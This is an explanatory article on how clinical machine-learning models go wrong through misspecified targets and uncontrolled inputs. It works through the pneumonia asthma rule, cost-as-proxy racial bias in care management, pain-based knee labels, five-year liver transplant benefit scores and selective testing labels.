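# Objective misspecification and uncontrolled input variables in clinical machine learning

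## How a clinical model gets its target and its inputs

A clinical machine-learning model is a formula that developers fit to the records of past patients. It takes in facts about a new patient (age, blood pressure, findings from a chest X-ray) and returns a number, such as the probability of dying in hospital. Doctors, hospitals and insurers can use that number to help decide who gets a bed, a scan or a drug. Developers mostly judge these models by how well the predictions match the records, but a model whose predictions match well can still hurt people.

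Objective misspecification is a gap between what training optimises and the medical value the developers had in mind, so the model learns to predict the wrong thing accurately. An uncontrolled input variable is information that predicts the recorded answer for reasons other than the patient's condition, such as the treatment a hospital tends to give, and that developers neither removed nor adjusted for. People often treat the two as one problem, partly because an often-repeated example, a pneumonia model from the 1990s that predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, contains both.

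### Medical values, and whose they are

"Medical values" covers benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, the patient's own preferences, and fair access to care. These can conflict within a single consultation. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy whose height has always been at the 10th percentile, meaning that about nine in ten boys his age are taller. No known mutation or disease explains his height. His growth hormone peaks at 8 on a stimulation test, where the usual US cut-off for normal is 10 and many other countries use 7. Whether he counts as deficient therefore depends on the cut-off, and neither cut-off takes account of what he wants.

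A doctor deciding whether to prescribe growth hormone to a boy might weigh two years of daily injections, with rare side effects, against little or no gain in adult height. The boy might think even 2 cm is worth it. The insurer and the drug maker may each see it differently, and if the insurer's budget is fixed, fair access also matters. A developer building one model to advise on such cases could train it to maximise height gained, minimise side effects, or minimise spending on boys who will grow anyway. Each of these objectives is coherent and would suit at least one of the parties.

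Medical decision analysis, a field that dates from the 1950s, handles this by keeping probabilities apart from utilities, which are numbers for how much someone values an outcome. The expected utility of an option *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome),

summed over the possible outcomes. A predictive model can supply P. U has to come from a person. One way to get it is the standard gamble: a patient chooses between some years in poor health for certain and a gamble that gives the same number of years in normal health with probability *p* and death otherwise. The *p* at which the patient stops caring which option they get yields the utility of the poorer health state. As Yu and colleagues stress, the utilities of competing parties can be fundamentally incompatible. Better prediction won't settle the boy's case, because the disagreement is mostly about U.

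### From a value to an outcome

A chain connects a medical value to what happens to a patient: value, construct, label, loss function, prediction, threshold, action, outcome. The pneumonia project is a useful example because its researchers documented their choices unusually well. Teams at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) give two reasons in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*: home treatment is likely to cost less, and people with mild pneumonia are typically more comfortable at home.

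The construct is what clinicians care about but cannot read directly from data. Here it is roughly how much danger a patient would be in at home. The construct can already omit part of the original value. In a footnote, Cooper and colleagues list other things a doctor would need to consider, including nonfatal complications, time to recovery, whether family can help, and what the patient prefers. The target includes none of these.

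The label is the recorded value that a model learns to predict. Cooper and colleagues used a database of 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 US hospitals in the late 1980s, and their label was death in hospital within 60 days. Someone who went home and died a week later counted as alive. A bigger problem was that every patient in the database was an inpatient, so it held no information about how people fare at home. Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. Testing this by sending patients home at random would have been unethical.

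Clinical experts chose 46 inputs covering medical history, physical examination, laboratory results and X-ray findings. The recorded values were the most abnormal ones from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some could date from well after the decision to admit. The database stored both "normal" and "not mentioned in the chart" as zero. None of the inputs described the treatment a patient went on to receive.

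The next choice is the loss function, the formula for prediction error that training tries to minimise. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) showed how much this choice matters, using the same patients. When a missed death was penalised no more than a false alarm, the program produced rules that were 89.9% accurate on 4,352 test patients but put 422 of the 451 patients who died in the "low risk" group. Calling every patient low risk would have been 89.6% accurate. When a missed death was penalised thirty times as heavily as a false alarm, only 15 of the patients who died were in the low-risk group, and accuracy fell to 44.6%. The doctors on the project wanted about 1% mortality among patients labelled low risk, so the model they needed misclassified more than half of all patients.

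Developers usually check a model's AUROC and its calibration. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, and 0.5 is chance. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) reached an AUROC of 0.857 on the same 14,199 patients studied two decades earlier. Given one patient who died and one who survived, their model ranks the one who died as riskier about 86 times in 100. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, if a model gives 200 pneumonia patients a 10% risk of death, about 20 of them should die. Both measures compare predictions with the label, so they can't detect whether the label is a poor stand-in for the construct.

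A threshold then turns the number into a recommendation. That 1% figure was a judgement about how many deaths are tolerable among people sent home, and nobody could have derived it from the data. Yu and colleagues note that cut-offs on estimated kidney function help determine who is eligible for a transplant. Those cut-offs are also judgements that could not have been derived from the data.

The last two links, action and outcome, depend on people. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that introducing a predictive model amounts to a change of policy, and that accurate models can fail to improve outcomes because of what happens after the prediction. They cite an outside evaluation in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used sepsis alarm, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised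 patients. Staff who get that many alarms may well stop heeding them. Cooper and colleagues anticipated this problem in 1997 when they proposed a trial that would randomise clinicians to work with or without the model and compare deaths, serious complications and the number of patients treated at home.

### The asthma rule

One method in the pneumonia project produced if-then rules that people could read. Caruana (2017) reports in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that, according to one of these rules, a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so the researchers took the rule to the next project meeting.

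The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Staff then treat them as high risk, admit them at once and often send them straight to intensive care. On this account, that care worked so well that asthmatic patients died less often than other patients. The pattern was dangerous because of how the project planned to use the prediction. A model that rated asthmatics as low risk could recommend sending them home without the care that had kept them alive.

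Caruana and colleagues stated the intensive care part of this explanation as fact in 2015, but Caruana's 2017 account is more tentative. Neither account gives figures for how many of the asthmatic patients went to intensive care. The explanation is a plausible reading by experienced doctors, but at least one other mechanism could have contributed.

In causal inference, a confounder is a variable that influences both an input or treatment and the outcome, creating a misleading association between them. For example, very ill patients are more likely to go to intensive care and also more likely to die, so intensive care can look deadly in raw records. The asthma pattern is slightly different because asthma leads to the extra care, which in turn affects survival.

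A collider is a variable caused by two others, and looking only at cases with one value of it creates an association between its causes. Hospital admission is a collider because severe pneumonia gets people admitted, and so does asthma with milder pneumonia. Among inpatients, asthma will therefore tend to go with milder pneumonia even if the two are unrelated in the wider population. Since the database contained only inpatients, some of asthma's apparent protection could have come from this selection rather than from better treatment. Caruana and colleagues do not separate the two explanations, but either one makes the prediction unsafe for deciding whom to send home.

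Standard testing would not have caught the problem, because the researchers had split their patients at random into a training set and a test set. The asthma pattern held in both, so a model that used it would score better on the test.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but nobody could see what they had learned. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a visible weight. The researchers still decided against using the neural networks. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, which they could have dealt with, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients. They worried more that the networks might have learned similar patterns nobody had noticed. Perhaps pregnant women also got aggressive treatment and so also looked safe to send home. The project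 used logistic regression instead, because although it had also learned the asthma pattern, the researchers could fix that by changing one weight. The case is evidence of a hazard, but Caruana and colleagues report no patient whom the rule harmed.

The 2015 model aimed to get both accuracy and readability. It is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

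Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one input adds to or subtracts from the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. The pneumonia model had 56 such terms, and a doctor could view each one as a graph. The asthma graph showed lower risk, as the old rule had. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these results too. Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. Logistic regression scored 0.843 on these patients, and the less readable methods scored at most 0.849.

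To repair the model, an expert deletes the asthma term or redraws it so that asthma raises the risk. But the expert can't estimate the size of the increase from the data, because they include no asthmatic patients who stayed at home. Doctors inspecting the model will also catch only the terms that look odd to them. If treatment had made a condition seem less dangerous than it is, but still dangerous, its graph would have looked reasonable.

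*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects more sharply that editing the weight doesn't fix the underlying problem. The model was built to predict survival under usual inpatient care, but users wanted to know what would happen if they sent a patient home instead of admitting them. This objection seems right, and the original researchers, Ambrosino and colleagues, had partly conceded it when they renamed their two classes from "outpatient" and "admit" to "low risk" and "high risk" because inpatient data couldn't support a stronger claim.

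Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) tried to get closer to the construct in the follow-up study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. They used data from 2,287 patients at five institutions, including outpatients, and widened the label to cover death within 30 days, severe complications, and intensive care for emergencies such as respiratory failure or shock. This label is clearly better than death in hospital, but clinicians had still chosen who went home, so a patient's outcome still partly reflected that choice.

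### Telling the two failures apart

The asthma case has a misspecified objective, because the label recorded whether patients died under existing care, while the project was meant to predict how dangerous it would be for them to be at home. It also has an uncontrolled input variable. The model had no input for the care each patient received, so the asthma input became a proxy for it.

Either failure can occur without the other. For example, the pneumonia model's input can fail even when its objective is fine. Suppose an insurer uses the model to forecast hospital deaths and set money aside. Caruana points out that the asthma pattern is useful for this purpose, because the label now matches what the user wants. But the forecast holds only while hospitals keep rushing asthmatic patients into intensive care. If a hospital runs short of beds, more of these patients may die, and the model will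 still rate them as low risk.

The original plan of sending low-risk patients home could still be dangerous even if the developers removed every input that reflects care. Suppose they keep blood oxygen, which is a direct sign of disease. If hospitals reliably save patients with low oxygen by treating them, the model will still rate those patients as fairly low-risk, and some of them would die at home. Changing the inputs further won't fix this, because the label contains no deaths at home for the model to learn from.

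Both problems occur in practice. A model that predicts a patient's future costs as a proxy for health need has the wrong objective, even if its inputs are clean. An X-ray model trained on correct diagnoses can still rely on a shortcut, such as a mark that identifies the hospital.

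## Proxy targets: cost, use of care and recorded severity in place of health need

Many hospitals and insurers in the United States run high-risk care management programmes for people with complicated illnesses. Patients in these programmes receive dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so organisations use an algorithm to score everyone they cover and look for candidates among the highest scores. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year.

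*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm using its scores, inputs and label, and the patients' later health records. Outside researchers rarely get all of these for a product in use. The algorithm was used in a programme to help people with complex health needs, but its label was the cost of each patient's care in the coming year.

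### A score that predicted cost well

The sample covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All had insurance and received primary care through one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the algorithm used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and itemised costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified for enrolment any patient who scored above the 97th percentile. It asked the primary care doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider whether those patients would benefit.

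At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A count of conditions is crude, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier trials and long-term studies, differences of that size correspond to mortality differences of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

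To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers ran a simulation in which they repeatedly replaced a White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to forecast, which no algorithm would know in advance, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of how poorly the score tracked illness than as the share a better model would reach. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and were therefore already overrepresented in the top group at 17.7%, so comparing those two percentages alone might have suggested that the algorithm favoured them.

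A score R is calibrated across race for some quantity Y if patients with the same score have the same average Y whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same costs but very different numbers of chronic conditions. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. Patients with similar costs could differ in health because the health system spent less on Black patients who were just as ill. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, and $1,144 less if the specific conditions were also the same. If a Black patient with five conditions costs as much as a White patient with four, a model that predicts cost perfectly will give them the same score.

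Lack of insurance can't explain the spending gap here. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that come with poverty, such as transport, inflexible jobs and child care, and to mistrust and discrimination. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered than those assigned to a White doctor. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which is what one would expect if they often received care late.

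Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent any of this, because the gap was in the label. Predicting that label more accurately would not have helped either.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a proxy for health need, since cost is reliable and well measured. That seems true only if the check treats use of care as the thing to measure. Comparing a score with patients' health, separately by race, is also a fairly ordinary validity check, and cost failed it. But the industry judged algorithms' accuracy by how well they predicted cost, as the Society of Actuaries did when it evaluated the ten most widely used, including this one.

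### Changing the label

If the label is the problem, changing only the label should help. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three new models in the same way, again without race as an input. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted health, measured as the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They trained each model on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

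| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models are fairly similar on the first three measures, and a developer could defend any of them on those numbers. But the Black share of the group nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom row.

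Doctors had the final say over many enrolments, so they could have corrected the score, but they hardly did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance (Obermeyer and colleagues report P = 0.83). If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, 26.9% would have been Black.

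After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. When the paper came out in October 2019, the researchers were working unpaid with the company on a better version, which they hoped would go into a future release. The 84% reduction was measured on past data, and the paper does not report patient outcomes under a changed score.

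This is strong evidence that changing the label can remove much of a racial gap in scores. But the researchers could find the gap only because they had health records to compare with the costs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a method that aims to flag a bad label early, from a small sample.

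AEquity uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Developers take the patients in one group who count as high-risk under a given label and train the autoencoder on growing numbers of them. The reconstruction error falls as the sample grows. The method uses how sharply the error curve bends to estimate how many patients the network needs to learn the group, and reports this number as a base-2 logarithm. Developers then repeat the process for the other group. If the two values differ a lot, the label probably selects different sorts of people in each group. Developers compare candidate labels this way and choose the one with the smallest difference.

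Gulamali and colleagues tried this on health claims data with the same three labels, using 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White. For high-risk patients, the two races differed by 0.47 under the total-cost label (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), which on a base-2 scale means one group needed about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. The difference was also significant under the avoidable-cost label. There was no clear difference when the label was active chronic conditions (interval −0.04 to 0.16). The method therefore reached the same ranking as Obermeyer and colleagues with about 3% of the available data. Among low-risk patients, the races still differed under every label, though least for chronic conditions.

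The method found the right answer, which is encouraging, but the answer was already known in this case. AEquity also measures only whether the selected Black and White patients resemble each other, and they could do so under a label that has little to do with need, such as having a broken wrist. Someone with medical knowledge still has to propose sensible candidate labels, and Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that better labels can be slow and costly to produce. They also note that AEquity can't establish why two groups differ.

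### Benefit, need and cost

A care management programme should arguably take the people it would help most. For a patient with characteristics *x*, that benefit is

E[health with a place | *x*] − E[health without a place | *x*].

Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without an intervention, so estimating benefit is a problem in causal inference. Health systems avoid this problem by assuming that the people with the greatest need will benefit most, which lets them predict need instead. Developers then replace need with cost, because insurance claims contain detailed costs but no measure of need.

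The new label in Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment fixed much of the second substitution, of cost for sickness, but did not address the first, of sickness for benefit from extra care. The sickest patients would not always benefit most. Someone with kidney failure who already sees clinicians several times a week for dialysis may gain little from one more nurse. Someone with fewer conditions, whose diabetes is out of control because they keep missing appointments, might avoid an amputation with that nurse's help.

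Obermeyer and colleagues don't estimate how much the programme helped anyone, so their results can't show that choosing sicker patients would have produced more health. Their laboratory results make it plausible, because high blood pressure and high blood sugar are treatable and the Black patients whom the score passed over had more of both. This limitation doesn't favour cost as a label, since using cost also assumes that sicker patients benefit more, and further assumes that patients who cost more are sicker.

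In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y\* for the outcome decision-makers care about, which nobody observes directly, and Y for the recorded proxy that a model predicts. Their causal diagram links both to the patient's characteristics and to the decision itself. In the care management case, cost is Y and need is Y\*, and a place on the programme could change both. A model that predicts Y\* perfectly under past decisions can therefore still be a poor guide to the next decision.

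Cost can be a reasonable target. An insurer setting next year's budget wants to know what its patients will cost, so for that purpose cost isn't a proxy. Care management programmes also exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the manufacturer's choice was reasonable on these grounds.

The defence is weaker than it looks, even for a payer that cares only about money. Such a payer should focus on avoidable costs, because these programmes mostly work by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they tend to increase spending on primary care and help at home. The patients selected by the model trained on total cost accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, compared with 21.5% for the model trained on avoidable cost. The second group was also 21.0% Black, compared with 14.1% for the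 first. A payer could therefore have served its own stated interest better while reducing the racial gap. The model trained on chronic conditions captured slightly less avoidable cost than the one trained on total cost, so on that choice of label the interests of the payer and the patients do conflict, and someone has to decide whose interests the programme serves.

Hospitals make a similar substitution when they predict readmission. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, examined four common models that estimate a patient's chance of readmission within 30 days of discharge. Hospitals can use these models to decide who gets extra follow-up. But readmission is a use of care, which depends on insurance, local resources and the patient's willingness to return. Wang and colleagues warn that the models could underestimate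 need in groups with poor access to care.

There is much less evidence of harm here than for the cost algorithm. Wang and colleagues found no validation study that compared any of the four models' performance in Black and White patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States have higher readmission rates than average, so the direction of the error isn't obvious. A patient who comes back because they are sicker gets the same label as one who comes back because nobody arranged a follow-up appointment, while a very ill patient who stays away is counted as a success.

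### Patients' pain in place of the radiologist's grade

A doctor's judgement may not be a safer label than an administrative record such as cost. In knee osteoarthritis, for example, radiologists grade severity from X-rays on a standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Black patients report considerably more knee pain than other patients, and most of that difference remains when researchers compare people with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or the grade may miss something inside the knee.

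*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), by Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, trained a neural network on knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported instead of the radiologist's grade. If the network can predict pain from the X-ray alone, then something visible in the image is correlated with the pain.

The racial gap was 10.6 points on the KOOS, a 100-point questionnaire score for knee problems, and the median Black patient had worse pain than 75% of non-Black patients. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the gap (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%), which left about 9.6 points. Adjusting for the network's prediction accounted for 43% and left about 6.0 points.

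Slides on the study hosted by the National Academies give a ratio of 4.7 between the two percentages, with a confidence interval from 3.2 to 11.8, so the direction of the improvement is clear but its size is quite uncertain. The network also explained 2.0 times as much of the income gap in pain as the grade did, and 3.6 times as much of the education gap. According to the same slides, using the network's severity score instead of the radiologist's in an eligibility rule for patients with severe pain would double the fraction of Black patients' knees that qualified.

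This is good evidence that the standard grade leaves out features of the knee that matter to patients. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes the study as answering the question definitively, which slightly overstates the evidence. An X-ray can contain traces of things other than joint damage, such as body weight or the imaging equipment, and a network could use those to predict pain. More than half of the gap remains unexplained, so stress and other causes outside the knee could still be important.

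Using the label elsewhere would take some work because clinics record pain inconsistently, as Gichoya notes in a commentary on the study. To show that the new measure adds value, researchers would need images over time, linked to the drugs and procedures each patient received. Those data would also begin to show whether the patients with the most pain visible on an X-ray are the ones an operation would help most, which neither the grade nor the pain score can show.

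### The right outcome over too short a period

The UK's system for allocating donated livers tries to predict benefit directly. Since March 2018, it has offered livers from donors who died of brain death to patients on a national list, ranked by how many years of life each is predicted to gain from the transplant. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes an earlier simulation that compared this policy with the one then in use and with allocation by need or by utility. In the simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life across the population. The Transplant Benefit Score used for ranking includes 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*.

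This avoids the assumption that the sickest gain most, because the score subtracts a patient's expected survival without a transplant from their expected survival with one. But the score looks only five years ahead. If S₁(*t*) is the probability of being alive at time *t* with the transplant and S₀(*t*) is the probability without it, the gain is roughly

∫₀⁵ [S₁(*t*) − S₀(*t*)] d*t*.

Nobody can gain more than five years under this formula, whatever happens afterwards.

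Younger patients lose out whenever they are expected to survive longer without a transplant than older patients who are otherwise similar. A 30-year-old who would live about three of the next five years without a transplant, and all five with one, scores two years, even if the transplant would let her live another thirty years after that. A 62-year-old who would live one year without a transplant, and four and a half of the next five with one, scores three and a half. He gets the liver, even if he would die in his early seventies. A simulation that counted years over the same short period would not detect this disadvantage.

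The five-year limit has some justification. Longer-range predictions are less reliable and require decades of follow-up, by which time surgery will have changed. Counting every remaining year of life would also push many older patients far down the list, which many people would consider unfair. But the choice of period, which can look like a technical detail, does much to determine how younger and older patients rank against each other. The period also affected the results when Gulamali and colleagues applied AEquity to a US national health survey. The difference between Black and White people was 1.00 when the label was death within one year and 0.60 when it was death within five.

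### When the label suits the institution

The nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility or other setting after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth, which owns the tool's maker, naviHealth, has used it for patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance scheme for older people. Patients want to stay in care until it is safe to go home, but the insurer saves money if they leave sooner.

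Past lengths of stay, a natural label for this kind of prediction, record use of care, as readmissions do. One patient's stay may have ended because she could walk again, and another's because her insurer stopped paying. If both left after 16 days, they have the same label. A model trained on such records could learn patterns in past payment decisions as if they were patterns in recovery.

In a class action filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, families of patients who had died alleged that UnitedHealth used the tool's predictions to cut off payment against doctors' advice. They also alleged that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denied that the tool makes coverage decisions and described it as a guide for planning care. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of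 good faith to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

Even if the 90% figure is right, it isn't the tool's error rate, although people often quote it that way. Very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than those who don't. The figure also concerns decisions to stop paying, which can be wrong even when the tool's prediction is right. Suppose the tool correctly predicts that patients of a certain kind have a median stay of 16 days. An insurer that ended coverage on day 16 would stop paying too early for the roughly half of these patients who need longer.

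The cost algorithm is much better evidence than nH Predict of the harm a proxy label can do, because Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the label and the patients' health records, and the manufacturer confirmed the result on its own data.

### The right outcome under the wrong care

A label can be accurate, of the right kind and from the right period, and still be wrong for the decision. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this target specification bias, which occurs when the recorded label does not match the outcome as decision-makers define it. In medicine, this is usually because the label describes what happened under the care patients received, whereas doctors want to know what would happen under some other arrangement.

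Tal's main example is the pneumonia model. Its labels recorded deaths, correctly as far as anyone knows, but the doctors wanted to compare patients' risks as if everyone had received the same care.

Tal distinguishes target specification bias from clerical errors, such as recording a death as a survival, from diagnostic tests that miss a disease, and from what Tal calls proxy bias, where developers use a different kind of quantity, such as cost in place of illness. Better labels can at least partly fix proxy bias, but they can't fully fix target specification bias, because no hospital has records of what would have happened if it had treated everyone alike.

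Tal suggests a remedy from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom that no magnetic field, heat or other atom disturbs. No laboratory can produce such an atom, so metrologists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from this ideal and include the uncertainty of that estimate in the clock's stated accuracy. Similarly, Tal wants developers of clinical models to write down what should be equal in the imagined scenario, form hypotheses about how real care differs from it, and test these with causal methods and clinical knowledge. They would then report the model's accuracy against the imagined scenario, with a margin of uncertainty. Collecting more data from the same hospital would not help, because the hospital would still treat asthmatic patients differently.

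Accuracy and fairness conflict less often than people assume. Raising the pneumonia model's predicted risk for asthmatic patients makes it less accurate by the usual measures, because its predictions match the labels less well. But the change also brings the predictions closer to what the doctors wanted to know, and stops the model from giving vulnerable patients low priority for care.

The difficulty is choosing which scenario to imagine. "The same care for everyone" could mean ordinary ward care, intensive care or staying at home, and an asthmatic patient's risk would be different in each. To decide whom to send home, the doctors needed the risk at home. Tal's framework lets doctors ask for a separate prediction under each treatment, but the phrase "all other things being equal" doesn't specify which treatment to assume. Tal also gives no worked example of a margin of uncertainty for a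 clinical model, and says that methods for reporting one are at an early stage. For the pneumonia data, the margin would have been largely guesswork because no patient in the database had stayed at home.

The label that did best in the care management study, a count of active chronic conditions, has the same weakness. It reflects how ill people were under the treatment they were getting, so a patient whose blood pressure is normal only because of good care can appear to need little. It also includes only conditions that a clinician has diagnosed and recorded. If Black patients in that hospital were less likely to get a diagnosis, even the 26.7% figure would be too low.

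## Diagnoses recorded only for patients who were tested

A disease gets into a patient's record only if somebody looks for it, and the tests can be expensive or risky. To confirm a blocked heart artery, doctors perform a coronary angiogram, in which they thread a tube into the heart's arteries (catheterisation), inject dye and take X-rays. To confirm most cancers, they need a biopsy. Records therefore hold a definitive answer only for patients whom a clinician sent for the procedure.

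Researchers call these selective labels. The usual example, given in *The Selective Labels Problem*, is bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never finds out whether they would have missed their hearing. Medicine has many similar cases. For example, when doctors withdraw treatment, nobody learns what chance the patient had of recovering.

The missing diagnoses do harm mainly because doctors don't choose patients for testing at random. They test the patients who worry them, partly because of information the model never receives, such as how much pain someone is in. Guerdan and colleagues use a causal diagram in which the human decision depends on both recorded facts and unrecorded context, while the algorithm's prediction depends only on the recorded facts.

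Some developers fill the gaps by labelling every untested patient as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) point out in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that many sepsis models do this automatically because they define sepsis by laboratory results. If doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, they miss more cases in that group, and those patients are labelled healthy. A model trained on these labels can underestimate the group's risk, which gives doctors a reason to keep undertesting it. Chang and colleagues show this in theory and in simulations, not in a deployed model. They also find that uneven testing creates no gap in performance if both groups have the same mix of characteristics and these relate to disease in the same way, because the model can't distinguish the groups.

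### How testing can reverse a ranking

Other developers leave untested patients out, so every remaining label comes from a real test. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that the resulting model can still rank untested patients backwards.

Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart muscle. Some forms leave clear marks on an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, but others can occur with a normal ECG. A model whose only input is the ECG can detect the forms that appear on it but has no information with which to detect the others.

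Selective testing makes hidden disease look predictable, though it would be hard to predict if every patient had an angiogram. A doctor may order an angiogram because a patient's ECG is abnormal. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets one only if something else alarmed the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood test, and hidden disease often causes those signs. Among tested patients, a normal ECG is therefore associated with hidden disease, even if the two are unrelated in the wider population. Testing is a collider here, as hospital admission was in the pneumonia data.

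Let π be the share of all patients with hidden disease, which by assumption is the same whatever the ECG looks like. For patients with a particular ECG *x*, let *a*(*x*) be the probability that doctors test someone who has hidden disease, and *b*(*x*) the probability that they test someone who doesn't. The odds of hidden disease are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it. By Bayes' rule, they are

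among tested patients: π/(1 − π) × *a*(*x*)/*b*(*x*)

among untested patients: π/(1 − π) × [1 − *a*(*x*)]/[1 − *b*(*x*)].

Suppose 10% of patients with a normal ECG have hidden disease, and doctors test 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 such patients, 100 have hidden disease and doctors test 90 of them. They also test 90 of the 900 others. Half of the 180 tested patients therefore have hidden disease, compared with 10 of the 820 untested patients, or about 1%. The formulas give the same answer. They start with odds of 1/9 and multiply them by 9 for tested patients and by 1/9 for untested patients.

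Now suppose that doctors are equally likely to test everyone with an abnormal ECG, whether or not they have hidden disease. The prevalence of hidden disease then stays at 10% among both tested and untested patients. Suppose also that visible disease affects 5% of patients with a normal ECG and 35% of those with an abnormal one.

| | All patients | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG, hidden disease | 10% | 50% | 1% |
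| Normal ECG, any disease | 15% | 55% | 6% |
| Abnormal ECG, hidden disease | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Abnormal ECG, any disease | 45% | 45% | 45% |

A model trained on the tested patients assigns a higher risk to a normal ECG than to an abnormal one, 55% against 45%. Among untested patients, the risk with an abnormal ECG is about seven times the risk with a normal one. The ranking reverses among tested patients because hidden disease is 40 percentage points more common in those with normal ECGs, while visible disease is only 30 points more common in those with abnormal ECGs. These figures are approximate because they add the rates of the two diseases. Exact counts for normal ECGs give a risk of 53% among tested patients and 7% among untested patients, instead of 55% and 6%, and the ranking is the same.

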